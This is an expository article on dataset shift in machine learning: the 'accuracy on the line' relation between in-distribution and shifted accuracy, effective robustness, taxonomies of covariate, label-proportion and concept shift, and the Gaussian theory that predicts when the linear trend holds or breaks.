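# Kinds of dataset shift that break the link between in-distribution and shifted accuracy

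## What does it mean for shifted accuracy to follow in-distribution accuracy?

Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it is later used on. For example, a hospital might train a tumour detector on its own tissue slides, and a second hospital that stains its slides differently might then use the same detector. Or a conservation project might train a species classifier on photographs from one set of automatic cameras, then use it on photographs from new cameras elsewhere. The model is the same in each case, but its accuracy usually changes with the source of the data.

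Developers usually judge a classifier by setting aside part of the data they collected, training on the rest, and counting how often the model labels the set-aside examples correctly. That share is the model's in-distribution (ID) accuracy, because the test examples come from the same source, or statistical distribution, as the training examples. Shifted accuracy, more often called out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, is the accuracy of the same model, without retraining, on data from a changed source. Measuring it requires labelled examples from the new source, which often nobody has until the model is already in use. It therefore matters whether ID accuracy, which any developer can measure, is a guide to shifted accuracy.

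To check whether shifted accuracy follows in-distribution (ID) accuracy, researchers test many models on both kinds of data and plot each model as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and shifted accuracy on the vertical. A model that is equally accurate on both lies on the diagonal. In many such plots, the points lie below the diagonal but close to a single straight line, a pattern known as accuracy on the line.

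### The line on two rebuilt test sets

Researchers found the pattern while checking whether test sets had been overused. For about a decade, they had compared image classifiers on the same two test sets, CIFAR-10, with small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, with photographs in a thousand. They had also used those scores to tune their models, so the published accuracies might have reflected adaptation to those particular images. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new versions of both test sets for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They took new pictures from the original sources and followed the original labelling procedure as closely as they could. The new sets were CIFAR-10.1, with 2,000 images, and ImageNetV2, with 10,000.

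Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNetV2. Yet the order of the models hardly moved, and two formulas, with accuracies in percent, summarised the results:

$$\text{CIFAR-10.1: shifted} = 1.69 \times \text{ID} - 72.7$$

$$\text{ImageNetV2: shifted} = 1.11 \times \text{ID} - 20.2$$

ResNet-152, a widely used network, had an ID accuracy of 78.3% on ImageNet. The second formula predicts an accuracy of 66.7% on the new images, and the network's actual accuracy was 67.0%.

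The slope, 1.69 or 1.11, is the number of points of shifted accuracy that go with one extra point of ID accuracy. Both slopes exceed 1, so gains on the old test images came with larger gains on the new ones. If later models had improved mainly by adapting to the old images, their gains should have been smaller on the new ones and the trend should have flattened. Sampling error doesn't explain the drop in accuracy either, since it is at most about one point on 10,000 images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder for the models, probably because of small differences in how human annotators had selected them.

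### The probit scale and R-squared

A straight line in raw percentages cannot hold over the whole range. At an ID accuracy of 40%, the CIFAR-10.1 formula gives a shifted accuracy of −5%. Researchers therefore usually stretch both axes with the probit transform, written $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. On this scale the step from 50% to 60% covers 0.25 units, while the step from 89% to 99%, which removes ten errors out of every eleven, covers 1.10. The line becomes

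$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) = u \cdot \Phi^{-1}(\text{ID accuracy}) + v$$

with slope $u$ and offset $v$. Take $u = 1$ and $v = -0.35$, so that every model loses the same amount in probit units. A model at 90% then falls to 82%, and a model at 60% falls to 46%. Part of the observation that better models lose fewer percentage points is therefore a matter of scale.

R-squared is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line explains, and it equals 1 when every point is on the line. It depends on how much the models vary in accuracy as well as on how far they fall from the line. Suppose models scatter around a line with a standard deviation of 0.05 probit units. If their shifted accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.7, R-squared is 0.995. In a subset of similar models where that standard deviation is only 0.07, the same scatter gives an R-squared of 0.49. A line that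 clearly separates weak models from strong ones may therefore be of little help in choosing between the two best.

### The experiments of 2021

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, asked how far the pattern reached beyond rebuilt test sets. They used more than 3,000 trained models, from old methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture like the most similar training pictures, to convolutional networks and vision transformers. The fits on the probit scale were these:

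| Training data | Shifted test data | R-squared | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 (rebuilt test set) | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 (rebuilt test set) | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (same classes, ImageNet pictures) | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 (another benchmark) | 0.995 | 456 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images with altered brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
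| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 (rebuilt test set) | 0.996 | 219 |
| YCB-Objects (object poses) | Renderings with new light and texture | 0.975 | 39 |
| FMoW-WILDS (satellite images) | Images from later years | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam-WILDS (animal photographs) | New cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam-WILDS (animal photographs) | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

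The satellite result is perhaps the most informative because it comes from a practical task. The training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the shifted images from 2016 to 2018. The score is a model's accuracy in the world region where it performs worst.

Older theory did not predict this linear trend. It bounds the difference between the two accuracies by a distance between the two distributions, which allows a wide range of values and does not imply any trend within that range. Miller and colleagues offered a simple Gaussian data model in which a line does arise. They also varied model size, training time and the amount of training data on CIFAR-10, down to 1% of the training set. Each change moved models along the same line.

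The same study reported exceptions. In Camelyon17-WILDS, where models detect tumour tissue in slides, the shifted data come from a hospital absent from the training set. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance level for a yes-or-no task) to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Some artificial corruptions also broke the trend. For example, R-squared was 0.44 for plain Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 images.

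### Three claims that can fail separately

The rebuilt test sets supported three claims that later discussion often conflates: accuracy drops under shift, models keep their ranking, and ID accuracy predicts the size of the drop. Three invented models with ID accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90% show how each claim can fail while the other two hold. The table gives their shifted accuracies.

| The claim that fails | Model A (ID 70%) | Model B (ID 80%) | Model C (ID 90%) |
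|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drops | 72% | 82% | 92% |
| The ranking survives | 65% | 60% | 55% |
| ID accuracy predicts the drop | 40% | 78% | 79% |

In the top row, every model gains two points, so their order stays the same. Accuracy can also rise under shift with real data. Recht and colleagues built a second version of ImageNetV2 from the pictures that annotators had selected most consistently. Average accuracy on it was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set, and the models still followed a line closely.

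In the middle row, shifted accuracy also follows an exact line and equals 100 minus half the ID accuracy. Every model loses accuracy, and anyone who knows the line can calculate how much. But the slope is negative, so a developer who picks the model with the best ID accuracy gets the one with the worst shifted accuracy. A high R-squared doesn't rule this out, because it measures how close the points are to the line, not whether the line slopes up or down.

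In the bottom row, the model with the highest ID accuracy is still the best after the shift, but ID accuracy can't be used to predict how accurate each model will be. A line through A and C predicts 59.5% for B, which is 18.5 points too low, and the ranking alone shows only that B is between 40% and 79%. That is enough to choose a model, but not to decide whether any of them is safe to use. At Camelyon17's new hospital, ID accuracy was little help for either purpose, because models with the same ID accuracy varied widely in their accuracy there.

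### A pair of test sets and a population of models

Miller and colleagues defined the line for a pair of distributions and a family of models. One fixed function must turn the ID accuracy of every model in the family into its shifted accuracy, within a stated margin. The line may therefore disappear if the family changes, even if the distributions stay the same. They gave the deliberately impractical example of a classifier that answers properly some of the time and otherwise guesses at random. Varying the share of guesses produces models that sit above the CIFAR-10 line. A family can also be too small to show whether a line exists. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reports no strong correlation between ID and shifted accuracy for the worst-served group of examples, but this result is based on five training runs that differed only in their random seed.

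The line also serves as a yardstick for methods that are supposed to make models robust. A new method may raise shifted accuracy simply because it raises ID accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore subtracted what the line predicts. They called the remainder effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \text{shifted accuracy of } f - \beta(\text{ID accuracy of } f)$$

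Here $\beta$ is the line fitted to standard models. By the ImageNetV2 formula above, a model with 80% ID accuracy should score 68.6% on ImageNetV2. If it scores 72%, its effective robustness is 3.4 points. A model with 85% ID accuracy that scores 74% has higher shifted accuracy than the first model, but its effective robustness is about zero.

Effective robustness can mislead when taken alone. Taori and colleagues tested models trained to resist tiny, deliberately harmful changes to images, and scored them on the worst of several neighbouring video frames. On one video test set, these models were on average 6.7 points above the line. But their shifted accuracy was on average 8.5 points lower than that of comparable models without the special training, because their ID accuracy was so much lower.

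Among the 204 ImageNet models in that study, few methods gave any effective robustness on natural changes of data. The main exception was training on much larger and more varied collections, and even there the gains on rebuilt and similar test sets were about one or two points, and one network trained on 300 million images showed none. (ImageNet-A, a test set of pictures that one particular network had misclassified, gave a bent curve instead of a line.)

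CLIP departed much further from this trend. It learns from images paired with text and can then classify pictures from written class names, without training on the task. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that it closed up to 75% of the gap between ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) attributes this advantage mainly to the diversity of CLIP's training data. Size does not explain it, because a larger training set from the same distribution raises accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, as *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) points out. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) found that filtering CLIP's training images changed its effective robustness on drawings and other stylised pictures, but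 barely changed it on natural photographs, which the filtering had left in place. Broad training data seems to help when it includes images like those in the shifted test set.

Researchers therefore have to choose which test set's accuracy to plot on the horizontal axis. ImageNet is not obviously in-distribution (ID) for a model trained on images from all over the web. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) proposes using several ID test sets and fitting a plane instead of a line. It finds that this usually predicts shifted accuracy better than a single test set does, including for CLIP models.

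### Whether current pretrained models still follow a line

The R-squared values of 2021 come mostly from models that are now obsolete, but benchmarks for image classifiers still show the trend. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, audited the leading benchmarks and found the trend in most of them. They argue that this is a defect, because such benchmarks omit the most harmful shifts. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests classifiers on images that gradually worsen, also reports the correlation. In one family of transformers, larger models had higher shifted accuracy, but their higher ID accuracy accounted for all of the advantage.

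The fit can be much looser than in 2021. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 4,200 models per dataset, mostly of older designs. The correlation was 0.89 on wildlife photographs from a new camera and 0.86 on chest X-rays from a new hospital system, which correspond to R-squared values of about 0.79 and 0.74. They then searched the shifted data for examples that ran against the trend. On 55,000 of the 71,433 X-rays, models with higher ID accuracy tended to do worse (correlation −0.60). The search was designed to find such a subset, but they measured this correlation on models not used in the search. Accuracy averaged over a whole test set can therefore rise with ID accuracy even when accuracy on a subset containing most of the examples tends to fall.

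None of these studies repeats the ImageNetV2 measurement with current image models. For language models, the nearest equivalent compares losses, which are higher when a model gives the correct text a lower probability. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints, or saved states of models in training, and found that loss on test questions followed loss on general web text along a smooth curve. Changing the training text put models on a different curve, but changing the model size or replacing the usual transformer with the very different Mamba architecture made little or no difference. The models they trained themselves were small, at about 420 million parameters. Loss can also follow a curve while accuracy is no better than chance, as happened with Mamba on one science test. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*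 (2024) did find a line for accuracy, shared by language models that started from different text collections and were then trained on question answering. The suggested reason is that the collections resembled one another.

Rewording benchmark questions is a more direct way to check accuracy and ranking. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), paraphrases changed language models' scores but largely preserved their order. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reports that the ranking of 23 models was stable on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but changed more on a reading test and a medical test. On MMLU, larger models lost more accuracy (correlation 0.84 between size and drop). Larger models usually start with higher scores. If these did too, the gap between strong and weak models narrowed, whereas it had widened among the 2019 image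 classifiers.

The in-distribution ranking of models can also fail to predict their ranking under shift. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, ranked 18 open models that answer questions about images, first by their errors on questions about random objects, then by how often they reported objects that the scene suggests but does not contain, such as a remote control missing from a living room. The rank correlation was −0.15, which for 18 models is indistinguishable from zero. On test sets made up mostly of such misleading questions, the model with the lowest error on POPE, a standard benchmark for this kind of mistake, trailed the best available model by 3 to 21 points on average. The surroundings pointed to the wrong answer more often in these test sets, though the photographs themselves could be quite ordinary.

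## What kinds of dataset shift are there, and where do they overlap?

A classification dataset consists of pairs, each with an input $x$, such as a photograph, and a label $y$, such as a species. The joint distribution $P(x, y)$ gives the probability of every possible pair. In these terms, dataset shift is a change in $P(x, y)$. Either of two products gives the joint distribution:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

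$P(x)$ is how common each input is, and $P(y \mid x)$ is how probable each label is for a given input. $P(y)$ is how common each class is, and $P(x \mid y)$ describes what the inputs in each class look like. Each standard definition of shift specifies one factor that changes and another that stays the same. Which factor changes helps determine whether the linear relationship between in-distribution and shifted accuracy holds.

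### Five kinds of shift

In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes and $P(y \mid x)$ stays fixed. Storkey (2009), in the first chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, gives the example of predicting from people's smoking habits whether they will have lung cancer in five years. A ban on smoking in public places changes how many people smoke heavily, but a person with given habits runs the same risk as before. A model can still become less accurate because it learned from limited data and may fit well only where training inputs were common.

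In concept shift, $P(y \mid x)$ changes, so the same input has different label probabilities. *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift* (2026) gives the example of sorting newspaper articles into local and world news. The same report on the Lyon city council is local news in Lyon and world news in Toronto. Concept shift can also happen when label definitions stay the same. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, point out that the prevalence of a disease may depend on lifestyle factors missing from the data. Two patients with identical records can then have different risks in different places.

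In label-proportion shift, $P(y)$ changes and $P(x \mid y)$ stays fixed. Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, and a pandemic makes pneumonia much more common (Moreo, 2025, *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*). This is a label-proportion shift as long as the new cases look like the old ones on X-rays. If the new virus leaves different marks on the lungs, $P(x \mid y)$ also changes.

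The other two kinds require splitting the input into core features $c$ and spurious features $s$. A core feature keeps its relation to the label when the data source changes, while a spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. *Decompose-and-Compose* (2024) illustrates this with Waterbirds, a dataset in which models classify birds as waterbirds or landbirds. The bird is the core feature and the background is spurious, because most training pictures show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land.

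In cue removal, a feature the model used in training is absent or carries no information about the class. A field guide that prints every bird on a white page removes the background cue, as does a set of photographs in which both types of bird appear equally often on water and on land. In a spurious reversal, the cue still carries information but points to the wrong class. For example, ducks in a city park might mostly stand on the grass while sparrows gather around the fountain.

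### How one change can fit several definitions

By Bayes' rule, a label-proportion shift usually changes $P(y \mid x)$ too. Suppose a sign, such as a shadow on an X-ray, appears in 80% of class 1 and 20% of class 0. If the classes are equally common, the probability that a case with the sign belongs to class 1 is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.80$$

If class 1 makes up only 10% of cases, the probability is

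$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 0.31$$

The sign is as common in each class as before, and the classes mean the same thing, but class 0 is now the better guess for a case with the sign. If concept shift is defined as any change in $P(y \mid x)$, this is concept shift. But the change is very restricted, because the odds of class 1 fall by a factor of nine for every input, with or without the sign, whereas a new labelling rule can raise the odds for some inputs and lower them for others.

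The exception is a problem in which the classes never overlap. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) describes a model trained to recognize the digits 0 to 9 and then applied only to binary numbers. A clearly written 1 is still certainly a 1, however common 1s have become, so $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same while $P(x)$ changes. The shift meets the definitions of both label-proportion shift and covariate shift.

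Covariate shift usually changes the class proportions as well. Suppose that 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers develop lung cancer. If the share of smokers falls from 30% to 15%, the share of people who develop cancer falls from 3.7% to about 2.4%. Smokers also fall from 81% to 64% of the cancer cases, so $P(x \mid y)$ has changed and this is not a label-proportion shift. A change in class frequencies alone therefore doesn't show which kind of shift has occurred.

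Spurious reversal can also change $P(y \mid x)$. Suppose both classes are equally common, a distant bird's outline suggests the right class in 80% of pictures, the background matches the class in 90% of training pictures, and the two cues err independently within each class. The table covers pictures with a waterbird's outline against land.

| Data | Background matches the class | P(waterbird), from the outline alone | P(waterbird), from outline and land |
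|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 90% | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| After cue removal | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After spurious reversal | 10% | 0.80 | 0.97 |

The reversal does not change $P(y \mid c)$, but it raises $P(y \mid x)$ for the whole image from 0.31 to 0.97. A model that made the best use of both cues that the training data allowed would label this bird a landbird, and after the reversal that label would almost always be wrong.

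Within a single background, the same reversal is a label-proportion shift. Among pictures taken on land, the share of waterbirds rises from 10% to 90%, while the birds of each class look the same as before. The opposite shift happens among the water pictures. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) covers this case by defining a general kind of shift in which the probability of the label given some features changes, while the distribution of the remaining features, given the label and those features, stays the same.

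If the core feature settles the label, spurious reversal does not change $P(y \mid x)$. A clear close-up of a duck shows a duck on any background, so a reversal only changes how common each combination of bird and background is. Formally, this is covariate shift. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) calls tasks with such decisive core features one of the most canonical cases. Covariate shift therefore includes both slightly brighter pictures and the complete reversal of a cue. When $P(y \mid x)$ is fixed, a perfect classifier could remain perfect, but existing models may still lose accuracy or change order in accuracy.

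The classification also depends on which variables and labels the data include. If the patient records included the lifestyle factors that Liu and colleagues mention, the risk given the full record might be the same everywhere, and the concept shift would become a covariate shift. Coarse labels have a similar effect. González and colleagues explain that ecologists who count plankton often group many species into one class. When one species multiplies, its group becomes more common and also looks different on average, so $P(x \mid y)$ changes. With labels for each species, the same event would be a label-proportion shift.

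### Why the direction of causation matters

Causal knowledge can help predict which factor will stay fixed when another changes. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes between predicting an effect from its cause and predicting a cause from its effect. Forecasting cancer from smoking habits is causal prediction, because the input causes the label. Reading handwriting is anticausal, because the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the marks on the page.

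They assume that the mechanism connecting cause to effect is independent of how common the causes are. If $P(\text{cause})$ changes, there is no reason to expect $P(\text{effect} \mid \text{cause})$ to change with it. In a causal problem the mechanism is $P(y \mid x)$, so a new mix of inputs produces covariate shift. In an anticausal problem the mechanism is $P(x \mid y)$, so a new mix of classes produces label-proportion shift, and $P(y \mid x)$ changes as in the Bayes example. A classifier that estimates $P(y \mid x)$ directly can work well on anticausal data for years, but Storkey warns that good performance without a shift doesn't show that the classifier remains valid after one.

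Analysts usually can't tell from the inputs alone which change has occurred. If the X-rays arriving at a hospital start to look different, there may be more pneumonia, or pneumonia may look different. Tasche (2023) points out that several joint distributions of inputs and labels can match the same observed inputs perfectly. Analysts therefore need a further assumption, and many use the direction of causation to choose between covariate shift and label-proportion shift.

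Schölkopf and colleagues' argument covers one cause and one effect with no hidden common cause. Many real inputs contain both causes and effects of the label, a case that *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) addresses. For example, a doctor who suspects lung cancer may consider the patient's smoking history, a possible cause, and a persistent cough, a possible effect.

The causal direction can also depend on what the label means. The label of a wildlife photograph causes the picture if it is the species in front of the camera, but the picture causes the label if it is the name an annotator chose after looking at the picture. Liu and colleagues treat the picture as the cause when they argue that concept shift is less likely in computer vision than in tables of personal data. Schölkopf and colleagues treat the label as the cause for handwritten digits. Both descriptions can be true of one dataset,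 so "covariate shift" is not automatically the right name for a change in photographs.

### Disputes over terms

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) tried to standardise the vocabulary in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* after finding contradictory definitions in use. One paper had defined covariate shift as a change in $P(y \mid x)$, which most other definitions hold fixed. Their proposal did not end the disagreement, as the table shows. "Prior probability shift" and "label shift" are the usual names for label-proportion shift. The table includes *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023), which uses the terms more loosely than most papers.

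| Work | Covariate shift | Label-proportion shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storkey | $P(x)$ changes, $P(y \mid x)$ fixed | $P(y)$ changes, $P(x \mid y)$ fixed | Not among the listed kinds |
| Moreno-Torres and colleagues | As Storkey, but only if the input causes the label | As Storkey, but only if the label causes the input | $P(\text{effect} \mid \text{cause})$ changes, $P(\text{cause})$ fixed |
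| González and colleagues | As Storkey, but $P(x \mid y)$ must also change | As Storkey | $P(y \mid x)$ changes, $P(x)$ fixed |
| Liu and colleagues | "X-shift": $P(x)$ changes | No separate term | "Y\|X-shift": $P(y \mid x)$ changes |
| Gardner and colleagues | Any change in $P(x)$ | Any change in $P(y)$ | Any change in $P(y \mid x)$ |

González and colleagues restrict concept shift to cases with a fixed $P(x)$ because the problem would otherwise be essentially unlearnable. That limit is sensible for designing a method, but the input distribution is rarely identical across two cities or two years, so applied strictly, the definition would exclude nearly all concept shift in real data. The broader definition of Liu and colleagues suits measurements on real data better, but it counts a pure label-proportion shift as both an X-shift and a Y|X-shift unless the classes are perfectly separable.

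Researchers also classify changed instruments in different ways. González and colleagues class a damaged sensor as covariate shift. Storkey has a separate category, domain shift, for changes in how people measure or describe the same underlying thing. For example, after twenty years of rising prices, a salary of 50,000 represents a lower real income, so $P(y \mid x)$ can change even if the effect of real income does not. The hospital with different slide stains could fit either category, depending on whether a given colour still indicates the same kind of tissue.

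Label-proportion shift causes the most frequent confusion. In *Machine Learning Q and AI*, Raschka describes a spam filter trained on half spam and then used on mail that is only 10% spam, but wrongly writes that $P(y \mid x)$ stays unchanged. In the Bayes example, which uses the same proportions, the probability fell from 0.80 to 0.31. Moreno-Torres and colleagues make the same mistake in their closing summary, although their formal definition correctly holds $P(x \mid y)$ fixed. The reverse confusion also occurs. Moreo cites a calibration method whose developers used the term "covariate shift" for a change from balanced to very unequal classes, and argues that "label shift" is the better name.

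### Drift, filtering and contamination

Moreno-Torres and colleagues separate kinds of shift from their causes, such as the passage of time or a biased selection of examples. Time can change any of the factors, often several at once. For instance, when Twitter doubled the maximum length of a tweet in 2017, the inputs changed for classifiers that tracked opinion about a politician. If opinion moved in the same months, the class proportions changed too. Calling a shift "temporal" therefore doesn't specify which factors changed. According to Gardner and colleagues, shifts in almost all real-world data normally involve an unknown mixture of changes in $P(x)$, $P(y)$ and $P(y \mid x)$.

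Selecting examples completely at random causes no shift. Selecting them by their inputs alone can cause covariate shift, and selecting them by class alone can cause label-proportion shift. Selecting them by both inputs and class can cause any of the three basic kinds of shift.

Adversarial filtering selects examples by both input and correct label, because it keeps only the candidates that a reference model gets wrong. Suppose the classes are equally common and the reference model in the Bayes example answers "class 1" when it sees the sign and "class 0" otherwise. Its mistakes are the class 0 cases with the sign and the class 1 cases without it. In a test set made only of these mistakes, the probability that a case with the sign belongs to class 1 falls from 0.80 to zero, even though every label is still correct and the classes are still equally common.

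Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. It usually affects the older benchmark that supplies the ID score, and it can leave the shifted data unchanged. Suppose a language model can answer 60% of a benchmark's questions unaided but has memorised the answers to a random 30% of the full set. Its measured ID accuracy is then 72%, while its accuracy on newly written questions is unaffected. On a plot of shifted accuracy against ID accuracy, the model's point moves straight to the right, so the model can look fragile under shift when the problem is an inflated ID score.

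## When does theory predict a line, a weaker trend or an inverted one?

Definitions of shift describe how the data change, but whether a set of models stays on a line also depends on what the models have learned. Miller and colleagues proposed a theory for linear classifiers on two classes of normally distributed inputs. This setting is far simpler than real image classification, but it gives an exact formula for when a line appears and when it breaks.

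### A line from two Gaussian classes

The two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, are equally common. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers. It equals a fixed vector $\mu$ in class $+1$ or $-\mu$ in class $-1$, plus independent normal noise in each number with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. A linear classifier has one weight for each number, collected in a vector $\theta$. It predicts $+1$ if the weighted sum $\theta^\top x$ is positive and $-1$ otherwise.

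In class $+1$, the weighted sum has a normal distribution with mean $\theta^\top\mu$ and standard deviation $\|\theta\|\sigma$, where $\|\theta\|$ is the length of $\theta$. The classifier is right whenever the sum is positive, and class $-1$ is the mirror image, so

$$\text{ID accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top \mu}{\|\theta\|\,\sigma}\right)$$

On the probit scale, ID accuracy is therefore just the ratio of signal to noise in the weighted sum. The shift then changes the class mean and the noise:

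$$\mu' = \alpha\mu + \beta\Delta, \qquad \sigma' = \gamma\sigma$$

Here $\alpha$ rescales the original difference between the classes, $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, $\beta$ is the distance the mean moves in that direction, and $\gamma$ rescales the noise. Putting the new values into the accuracy formula gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ID}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

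The first term is a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, the same for every classifier. All the scatter comes from the second term, which depends on the angle between the classifier's weights and the direction of the shift. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so this term is usually small. The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

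$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted}) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ID})\right| \le \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

The deviation from the line thus shrinks as one over the square root of the number of dimensions.

Suppose $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 1$. A classifier with 95% ID accuracy is at 1.645 in probit units, so its predicted shifted accuracy is $0.7 \times 1.645 = 1.151$ probit units, or about 87.5%. For a classifier with 90% ID accuracy, the prediction is about 81.5%. With $\beta = 0.5$, $\sigma = 1$ and 100 dimensions, the deviation from the prediction is at most 0.136 probit units with 95% probability, so the first classifier could score anywhere from 84.5% to 90.1%. With 100,000 dimensions, the same bound would put it within 0.1 points of 87.5%.

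Miller and colleagues simulated a shift with $\alpha = 0.7$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$ in 100,000 dimensions, and the linear classifiers followed the predicted line. Nearest-neighbour classifiers also followed it, although the theorem does not cover them.

This shift is generally not a strict covariate shift, because $P(y \mid x)$ changes too. In one dimension with $\mu = \sigma = 1$, an input of $x = 1$ belongs to class $+1$ with probability 0.88. If the mean shrinks to 0.7, the probability falls to 0.80. $P(y \mid x)$ stays fixed only if $\beta = 0$ and $\alpha = \gamma^2$. For example, $\alpha = 0.64$ and $\gamma = 0.8$ give a strict covariate shift with a slope of 0.8, but $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 1$ give the same slope with a changed $P(y \mid x)$. We therefore cannot tell from a line which kind of shift produced it. The theory also assumes that the two classes stay equally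 common and that the labels keep their meaning, so it does not cover changes in class proportions or labelling rules.

### When the shift depends on the models

The theorem assumes that the direction of the shift is independent of the classifiers. If someone chooses the direction using a classifier's weights, the second term need not be small. Miller and colleagues tested this by replacing $\Delta$ with a vector only 0.03 long that pointed directly against one classifier's weights. In 100,000 dimensions, this vector affects that classifier about ten times as much as a random vector of length 1 typically would. The linear trend no longer held, and the targeted classifier deviated from it most.

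Extra training data can break the independence in a way that improves shifted accuracy. In another simulation, Miller and colleagues added 50 or 100 training examples from a source resembling the shifted data. Shifted accuracy rose and ID accuracy fell, and the classifiers roughly followed a separate line for each amount of extra data. This fits the finding that models pretrained on broad data sometimes lie above the usual line.

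### When the noise changes shape

The theorem also assumes that the covariance of the inputs, meaning how much each feature varies and how features vary together, changes only by a scale factor. Two classifiers, each using a single feature, show why this matters. For the first feature, the class means are $\pm 1$ and the noise has a standard deviation of 1; for the second, the means are $\pm 0.1$ and the standard deviation is 0.1. Both classifiers have an ID accuracy of 84%.

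Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both features lowers the first classifier's accuracy to 76%, while the second's falls to 54% because the new noise is much larger than the signal it uses. If the added noise instead has the same standard deviation as each feature's original noise, both fall to 76%. Classifiers stay on one line when the added noise has the same covariance as the original data, but generally not when every feature gets equal noise.

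Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on the Gaussian noise that had given an R-squared of only 0.44 on CIFAR-10. That noise was isotropic, meaning it changed every pixel independently and by the same amount on average. They replaced it with noise of similar magnitude that had the same covariance as CIFAR-10 images, so neighbouring pixels tended to change together. R-squared rose to 0.93 for the same models.

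This is good evidence that the structure of a corruption matters as well as its strength. But the theory doesn't explain why all the corruptions in the study gave straighter trends for ImageNet models than for CIFAR-10 models.

Isotropic noise does not always produce a low R-squared either. In *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data*, Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter (2025) trained linear classifiers on features extracted by a CLIP model and found an R-squared of 0.93 for accuracy under Gaussian noise. These classifiers shared one set of features, so they had fewer ways to differ than the 2021 models. When classifiers use extracted features, the covariance of those features matters more directly than that of the pixels.

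### A line under strict covariate shift

Strict covariate shift can also produce a line, as LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2024) proved in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*. In their setting, the rule that determines the correct label stays fixed and only the covariance of the inputs changes. They study linear classifiers trained with a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, in the limit of many dimensions and many training examples. If the training inputs vary in every direction that matters for the shifted labels, the error rates satisfy

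$$\tan(\pi \cdot \text{shifted error}) = k \cdot \tan(\pi \cdot \text{ID error})$$

With $k = 2$, an ID accuracy of 95% corresponds to a shifted accuracy of 90.2%, and 90% corresponds to 81.7%. The constant $k$ does not depend on the amount of training data, the label noise or the strength of the penalty. It exceeds 1 when the shifted inputs vary relatively more in directions that matter little for the label. Taking logarithms of both sides of the formula gives a straight line on a scale that closely resembles a probit scale.

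When shifted data vary in directions absent from the training data, classifiers make errors that higher ID accuracy cannot remove. If features absent from the training data account for a sixth of the variation in the score that determines the shifted labels, a classifier with no ID errors would still mislabel 13.4% of the shifted examples. Shifted accuracy would still rise with ID accuracy.

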